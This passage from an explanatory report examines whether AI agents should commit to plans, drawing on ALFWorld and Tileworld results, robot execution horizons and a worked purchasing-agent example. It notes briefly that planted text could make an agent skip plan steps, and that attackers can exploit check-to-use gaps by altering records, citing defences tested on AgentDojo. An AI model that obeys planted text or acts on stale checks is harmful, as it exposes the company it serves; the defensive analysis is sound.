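The checker is also imprecise. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, so it may often be unclear whether an agent has kept to its plan. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the general finding that writing down a plan does not reliably make an agent follow it.

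An agent may be right to depart from a plan that isn't enforced, but the company then loses the protection that planning first was meant to provide. If the agent can skip a step because of something it read, an attacker can plant text that makes it skip a step.

### Asking the agent to commit

An easier measure than enforcement is to tell the agent to stick to its approach. Mehta and Datta (2026, *When Agents Commit Too Soon*) tried this with Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, on 100 questions that required searching for evidence. They ran each question ten times. After the first steps, they added either an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy, a neutral passage of the same length, or nothing. They measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

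| Added text | Variability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard agent) | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral passage | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variability by 28 percent compared with the neutral passage, but by only 15 percent compared with the standard agent, which is what a company would otherwise use. The 15 percent reduction was not statistically significant after Mehta and Datta corrected for multiple comparisons. The instruction did not improve accuracy either.

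The experiment measured consistency across separate runs, which is slightly different from keeping a plan. An agent that changed its mind at the same point in every run would have looked perfectly stable. Stable answers can also be wrong. In one analysis, 21 of the 94 questions had answers that were mostly consistent and mostly wrong in the runs without added text. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction generally, because it can make an agent persist in a mistaken interpretation.

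### Whether enforcing the plan gives better results

Oota and colleagues also ran the tasks with software that enforced different ways of planning. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's success rate was 0.48 with an unenforced plan and 0.92 with the best of these methods. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 0.36 and 0.44. The table of DeepSeek-V4's success rates shows that neither gain came from holding the agent to one fixed plan.

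| How the agent used its plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it as text, with no enforcement | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.472 |
| Had to follow one fixed plan | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.372 |
| Could revise the remaining plan after each step | 0.633 | 0.395 | 0.389 |
| Split the task into subgoals and delegated them | 0.840 | 0.442 | 0.537 |
| Ran several plans and kept the best result | 0.918 | 0.400 | 0.580 |

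The fixed plan improved results modestly on ALFWorld and hardly at all on SWE-bench Verified, where the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. On WebArena it did worse than the unenforced plan. The 0.92 result comes from running about three plans per task, each from a fresh copy of the simulated household, and having a model judge which went best. A company can't reset conditions after each purchase, so that result is weak evidence of how a purchasing agent would perform.

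The fixed plan had a higher average success rate than the unenforced one in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the same rate in one, and a lower rate in two, both on WebArena. Enforcement therefore seems to improve these agents' success rates more often than it reduces them, apart from any protection it gives against planted text.

The freedom to revise had less consistent effects. Agents that could revise the remaining plan after each step did better than agents with a fixed plan in seven of the 12 combinations and worse in five. Good's theorem doesn't cover these models, which had a limited number of steps and sometimes revised badly, so some of them did better with a fixed plan.

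## What it costs to keep a plan while the world changes

Good's theorem assumes that learning and choosing take no time or resources. In practice, an agent that reviews its plan after every step uses time and computation, and the world may change during each review. Suppose each review of the pending order costs the company 0.5. A single review after Tuesday's report adds 24 to the value of the order. Hourly reviews over two days cost 24 in total, which equals the full value of the right to cancel.

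An agent can therefore do worse by reviewing its plan too often, even if every review is sensible, or by carrying out a plan that has gone out of date. Researchers have measured both effects, first in simple simulated worlds and more recently with language models and robots.

### Plans as a way to save thought

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman calls people planning creatures because they often decide in advance what they will do. Bratman (1987) treats an intention as part of an incomplete plan that shapes the person's later reasoning. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting still has to work out how to get there, but they can ignore invitations that clash with it and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that they will be there.

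*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes a design for an AI agent. The longer the agent deliberates, the more likely it is that changes in the world will undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from. The design therefore includes a filter that discards options incompatible with the agent's existing plans. An override lists the conditions under which the agent considers such options anyway.

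Suppose the purchasing agent has placed Monday's order and another supplier then offers the same goods. The filter discards the offer unless it meets an override condition, such as a price below 80. If the condition is too easy to meet, the agent will often reopen its plan only to keep it, which wastes thought. If it is too strict, the agent will ignore offers it would have accepted. A binding delay is like a filter with no override condition.

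Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it, since an agent that reopens a question may reach the same answer. He also points out that the check for whether to reconsider must use fewer resources than the deliberation it might trigger, or the agent could deliberate every time. Such a check will sometimes be wrong, because one that always predicted the result would make deliberation unnecessary.

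Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough on some dimension that takes almost no effort to assess. Price is an obvious candidate for the purchasing agent, but if it looked only at price, it would overlook a more expensive supplier with much better goods.

Cariani notes that an agent doesn't need a separate filter when its computing power is effectively unlimited for the task. A language model that has two days to think about one order is probably close to that situation. But computing power does limit a company whose agent places 200 orders a day and reviews each one hourly for two days, because each day's orders need 9,600 reviews. A check that takes little computation could pick out the few orders worth reviewing and avoid most of those reviews.

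### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the value of commitment in 1991, using a simplified version of the simulation Tileworld. In the original, an agent moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes with tiles, while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff varied the agent's execution horizon, which is the number of planned steps it carries out before planning again. They compared horizons of one step, four steps and the whole plan. They also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

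In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, the agents that finished their plans before making new ones did best when planning was slow. When planning was quick, the agents that replanned along the way often did as well in fast-changing worlds. Kinny and Georgeff then let the committed agent replan early only if the hole it was heading for vanished. With this exception, it did better at every rate of change than the agents that frequently reviewed their plans.

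Pollack, one of the designers of the filter, repeated the experiment in a richer version of Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered anything until it had finished its current plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

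The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, although the difference was not enormous. It was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the 11 rates. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task.

As the rate of change increased, the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two effects that both strengthen as the world speeds up. An agent that stops to think has less time to respond to each new option, which favours commitment. But an agent that ignores new options also loses more, because it can complete only a small share of its tasks and each success matters more.

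The Tileworld results depend on thinking and acting competing for the same time. The purchasing agent can read a report in seconds and has until Wednesday to decide whether to cancel, so a review hardly delays anything. The results therefore give a company little reason to prevent that agent from revising its decision. They are better evidence for a rule to reopen the order when something specific goes wrong.

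### Language models that plan past what they can see

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using three current language models: DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They built 100 problems in each of two simulated settings. In Coin Collector, the agent has to reach a coin in a nine-room building. It knows which room the coin is in but not how the rooms connect. In a version of the ALFWorld household tasks, it has to find an object and move it to another room.

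The cautious agents planned only as far as their observations allowed, for example to the next unexplored room. The committed agents guessed the missing facts, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned only when the simulator rejected an action. In Coin Collector, Huang and colleagues also gave some committed agents ten statistics about the layouts. One was that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86 percent of problems.

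The table shows results for agents whose language model wrote the actions itself, averaged over the three models and the 100 Coin Collector problems. All three kinds of agent solved nearly every problem.

| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Committed, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Committed, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

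The committed agents needed about 40 percent fewer calls than the cautious ones when good statistics were available. Without good statistics, they needed only about 13 percent fewer and failed far more often along the way.

On these averages, a committed agent with statistics makes 1.8 fewer calls to the model than a cautious one but has 1.5 more failed attempts. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if a failed attempt is less bad than about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, the limit is about a fifth of a call. In the simulator, a rejected move leaves the agent where it was, but a purchasing agent that guessed wrongly might buy goods that nobody wanted, which would cost much more than another call.

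The 40 percent figure probably overstates the benefit of commitment itself. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems, so the statistics were always accurate. The cautious agents did not receive them, and might have saved many of the same calls by using them to choose which room to explore first.

The household results mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was among agents in which the model wrote a formal description of the problem and a standard planning program worked out the actions. The cautious agents of this kind failed more often than the committed ones. Another exception was Gemini, which Huang and colleagues ran on only 10 household problems because of cost. When Gemini wrote the actions itself, its cautious version used slightly fewer calls than its committed one, 4.7 against 5.0.

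Neither setting changed by itself while the agent was working. The connections between rooms stayed the same, and the committed agents failed mainly because they had guessed those connections wrong at the start. The experiment therefore measures how much performance suffers when an agent acts on a guess, while Tileworld also measures how much it suffers when an agent acts on a fact that has since changed.

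Even so, one result suggests that a language model may keep an assumption after seeing evidence against it. The committed agents that used formal descriptions treated the statistics almost as facts. With Gemini, failures that contradicted a connection already known to the agent rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem when the agent had statistics. In some cases it again assumed that a likely connection existed after seeing that it was missing. An agent that does this might keep a bad order after reading the report, even if it were free to cancel.

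A mixed strategy, in which the agent began with a complete plan and became cautious after a set number of failures, did fairly well. When the model wrote the actions itself, this strategy reduced failures with about as many calls as the fully committed agent made.

### Why robots sometimes do better by looking less often

Many robots predict a short sequence of movements from camera images, carry out the first part without using new images, and then predict again. The number of movements they carry out before predicting again is called the execution horizon. Success often rises at first as the horizon gets longer and falls only later, even though a horizon of one movement should be best if processing new images took no time or computation and the robot used each image well.

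Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, found this pattern in robot models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements. They explain it with two kinds of error. Each switch from one predicted sequence to the next causes a loss δ, because the two may not join smoothly. Within a sequence, the robot drifts away from what an expert would do, and they assume that this loss is *ke* ln *e* for a horizon of *e* movements, where *k* measures how fast the drift grows. A task of *L* movements has *L*/*e* sequences, so the total loss is

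(*L*/*e*)(δ + *ke* ln *e*) = *L*(δ/*e* + *k* ln *e*).

The loss per movement is smallest when the horizon *e* is about δ/*k*. With δ = 6 and *k* = 1, the loss is 6 at a horizon of 1, about 2.8 at a horizon of 6 and about 3.1 at a horizon of 15. Wang and colleagues use the formula only to show that a best horizon can exist. They also found that all the movements in a sequence drew on the same parts of the original image, so later movements relied on increasingly outdated information.

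The formula doesn't explain why switching is harmful. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the harm to the robot's short memory. The robot learns by imitating people, who remember what they have just done, but it usually sees only the last one or two images. If a person paused before picking up a table leg, the robot learns to pause too, but it can't tell from two images how long it has been pausing, so it may start another pause each time it looks again.

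Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on four simulated tasks, including screwing a leg into a table and fitting a gear onto a shaft. Their robots used the last two images to predict 15 movements at a time, then carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. Robots that learned from people did best when they carried out an intermediate number. Robots that learned from a program that needed no more memory than they had did best when they looked after every movement, and generally got worse as they carried out more movements between looks.

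For the table task, Zeng and colleagues then made the program behave more like a person, with pauses and repeated attempts to line up the parts, and the best horizon became longer again. They also gave robots that had learned from people a longer memory. With 16 or 20 images instead of two, the best horizon on the table task fell from 6 movements to 1 or 2.

With a long memory, looking often could give better results than committing to a plan. After 1,000 demonstrations by the more human-like program, the best robots with a long memory and a short horizon succeeded in 93.2 percent of attempts, compared with 90.6 percent for the best robot with a short memory, which carried out six movements at a time. The difference is small. In two tasks, real robots also did better with a longer memory and a shorter horizon, although each setting had only 20 trials.

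Besides compensating for poor memory, committing to a plan may limit the build-up of errors, because the robot makes fewer decisions. A small mistake can put a robot in a situation absent from its training, where it is more likely to make another. When Zeng and colleagues used only 100 demonstrations, even robots that had learned from the simpler program did best with a horizon of 4. With at least 200 demonstrations, this effect was much weaker than that of the demonstrator's memory.

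Old plans do more harm when objects are moving, but *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that frequent replanning doesn't always help there either. In its tests, a robot arm picked cubes from a conveyor belt. An early version of the arm's control model did best with a horizon of 5 movements, succeeding 71 percent of the time. A later version did best with a horizon of 15, at 67 percent. The later version barely moved at the start of each sequence. If it replanned too soon, its input was almost the same scene, so it predicted the same slow start and never moved past it.

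The time spent planning also affected success. At a horizon of 10 movements, robots succeeded in 20 percent of trials when they stood still to plan and in 60 to 75 percent when they planned while moving. Li and colleagues ran only 15 to 20 trials for each real-robot setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

They also tested a method that chose the horizon by how uncertain the robot was, and it never beat the best fixed horizon. A robot could be uncertain because two movements were equally good, and then looking again changed nothing. It could also be confident about a cube that was about to move away. Wang and colleagues had more success using the model's internal attention to its own planned movements. Their method shortened the horizon while the robot was grasping something and lengthened it while the arm was moving freely.

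By analogy, a company should check what its purchasing agent remembers before binding it to its decisions. If each review starts with only the current facts, the agent may reopen questions it settled on Monday, much as the robot repeats its pause. Its input should include Monday's decision and the reasons for it, but not the supplier's sales pitch.

### Facts that change after the agent checks them

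An agent often checks that some condition holds before it acts. For example, it might confirm that a customer still wants the goods before ordering them. If the customer cancels between the check and the order, the agent acts on outdated information. Computer security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. An attacker can also exploit it, for example by replacing a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it.

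Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the problem in AI agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of 66 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. They removed tasks that were unsuitable for the test, including those with only one tool call. They found that in 56 of the 66 tasks, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed.

The figure of 56 is a count of opportunities. Lilienthal and Hong did not measure how often a calendar or inbox changes between two calls, or how often an attacker would succeed in changing it.

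They tried three defences on an agent built with GPT-4o, now an old model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and act on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests were so specific that they left the agent few alternatives.

The second defence looked for risky pairs of tool calls and stopped the agent before it made the second call. It found 25 percent of the risky cases in AgentDojo's own solutions, but only 14 percent of those in the plans the agent wrote. The detector used only the tools' descriptions, while Lilienthal and Hong also considered the user's request when they labelled the tasks by hand.

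The third defence combined a risky pair of calls into one tool that performed both steps, so the agent no longer had to read the first result and think before making the second call. With all three defences in place, the average gap between check and use fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of runs with the problem fell from 12 to 8 percent.

The 12 percent looks low, because Lilienthal and Hong found the problem in 55 of 66 plans. It probably counts only the cases the automatic detector found, since 14 percent of 55 is about 8 plans, or 12 percent of 66. If so, the fall from 12 to 8 percent is a difference of about three tasks, and the true share remained far higher. The shorter gap is a more convincing result than this fall.

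### From a gap of seconds to a delay of days

TOCTOU-Bench doesn't include enforced delays, so this is an inference from its results. A two-day hold between a check on Monday and an action on Wednesday creates the same kind of gap, but one almost 100,000 times as long as 1.77 seconds.

Suppose a fact changes at random, on average once a week. The probability that it changes within *t* days is

1 − e^(−*t*/7).

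The probability that one such fact changes is about 3 in a million over 1.77 seconds and about 25 percent over two days. If the order depends on five such facts that change independently, the probability that at least one changes in two days is about 76 percent. Changes that would be rare between two tool calls are therefore to be expected during a long delay.

The formula applies less well to attackers, because they don't act at random. An attacker with a gap of under two seconds needs software that is ready to act at the right moment. If the gap is two days and the queue is public, an attacker can read the pending order and change the relevant record by hand.

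Combining the check and the action in one tool can help close this gap if the system checks again on Wednesday, because the last check and the payment could then happen within a fraction of a second of each other. It can't close the gap with Monday's check alone, because the hold deliberately separates that check from the payment.

### Shorten the delay, check again or void the plan

To compare the remedies, suppose the purchasing agent has a customer for the goods, which arrive on Wednesday. The company gains 50 if the customer still wants them then and loses 60 if not. The agent confirms the customer's interest on Monday, but customers drop out at random, at the once-a-week rate used above, and don't come back. The quality of the goods is no longer in doubt.

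With a binding two-day delay, the probability that the customer drops out is 0.25, and the order is worth about 22.7. The table shows what happens if the company shortens the delay or has the payment system check again before the order runs. It assumes the check is free and always correct.

| Delay | No further check | Check at execution |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 22.7 | 37.6 |
| One day | 35.4 | 43.3 |
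| One hour | 49.3 | 49.7 |

A shorter delay makes the Monday check more reliable, and more customers still want the goods when they arrive. Without a second check, the company would have to cut the delay to about 20 hours to do as well as it does with a two-day delay and a second check.

But a shorter delay also leaves less time for whatever the company wanted it for, such as the manager's review. The company can shorten the delay without this drawback only if nothing useful happens during the time it cuts.

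A check at execution, like the one Faramesh makes, keeps the full delay and prevents the purchase if the customer has dropped out. The agent stays bound by its earlier decision only if the payment system looks up the customer's order itself instead of letting the agent decide whether to go ahead.

The third remedy is to write the order so that it lapses as soon as a stated condition is met, such as the customer withdrawing. With a two-day delay, this is worth 37.6 in the example, the same as a check at execution. But if the customer drops out on Monday evening, the order lapses immediately and the company can use the 100 for something else, whereas a check at execution would leave the money idle until Wednesday.

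Voiding an order as soon as circumstances change is a disadvantage if the change might be temporary. Suppose the customer withdraws on Monday and returns on Tuesday. A check at execution on Wednesday would let the order run, but if the order had already been voided, a new one would have to wait two more days. A voiding condition therefore suits changes that are likely to last, while a check at execution suits facts that often change back, such as whether an item is in stock.

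The rule must also cover cases where nobody knows whether the condition holds. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) treats the preconditions of a planned action as assumptions. An agent may keep an intention without believing that its preconditions will hold, but must drop it if it comes to believe that they won't. Under the equivalent rule, the queue would run the order unless the company knew that the customer had withdrawn, while a stricter rule would require the customer to confirm first.

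Suppose half of the customers who drop out never say so, and a fifth of those who still want the goods fail to answer a request for confirmation. The two-day order is then worth about 30 under either rule. The stricter rule would be better if more customers dropped out silently, and the lenient rule would be better if more of those who still want the goods failed to answer.

van Zee and colleagues also show why voiding one action may not be enough. In their example, a household robot plans to buy food and then cook it. If it learns that it doesn't have enough money for the food, it has to drop the plan to cook as well. The purchasing agent might likewise have booked a van for Wednesday to deliver the goods to the customer. If the order lapses and the booking doesn't, the company will pay for an empty van, so the two actions need to share a condition.

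Stated conditions have the same weakness as the override in Bratman's design. If the company voids the order whenever anything changes, it will lose many good orders. With five facts that each change about once a week, about three-quarters of orders would lapse within two days, even if most of the changes were harmless. The committed agent in Tileworld did well because it dropped its plan only when its target disappeared, which made the rest of the plan pointless.
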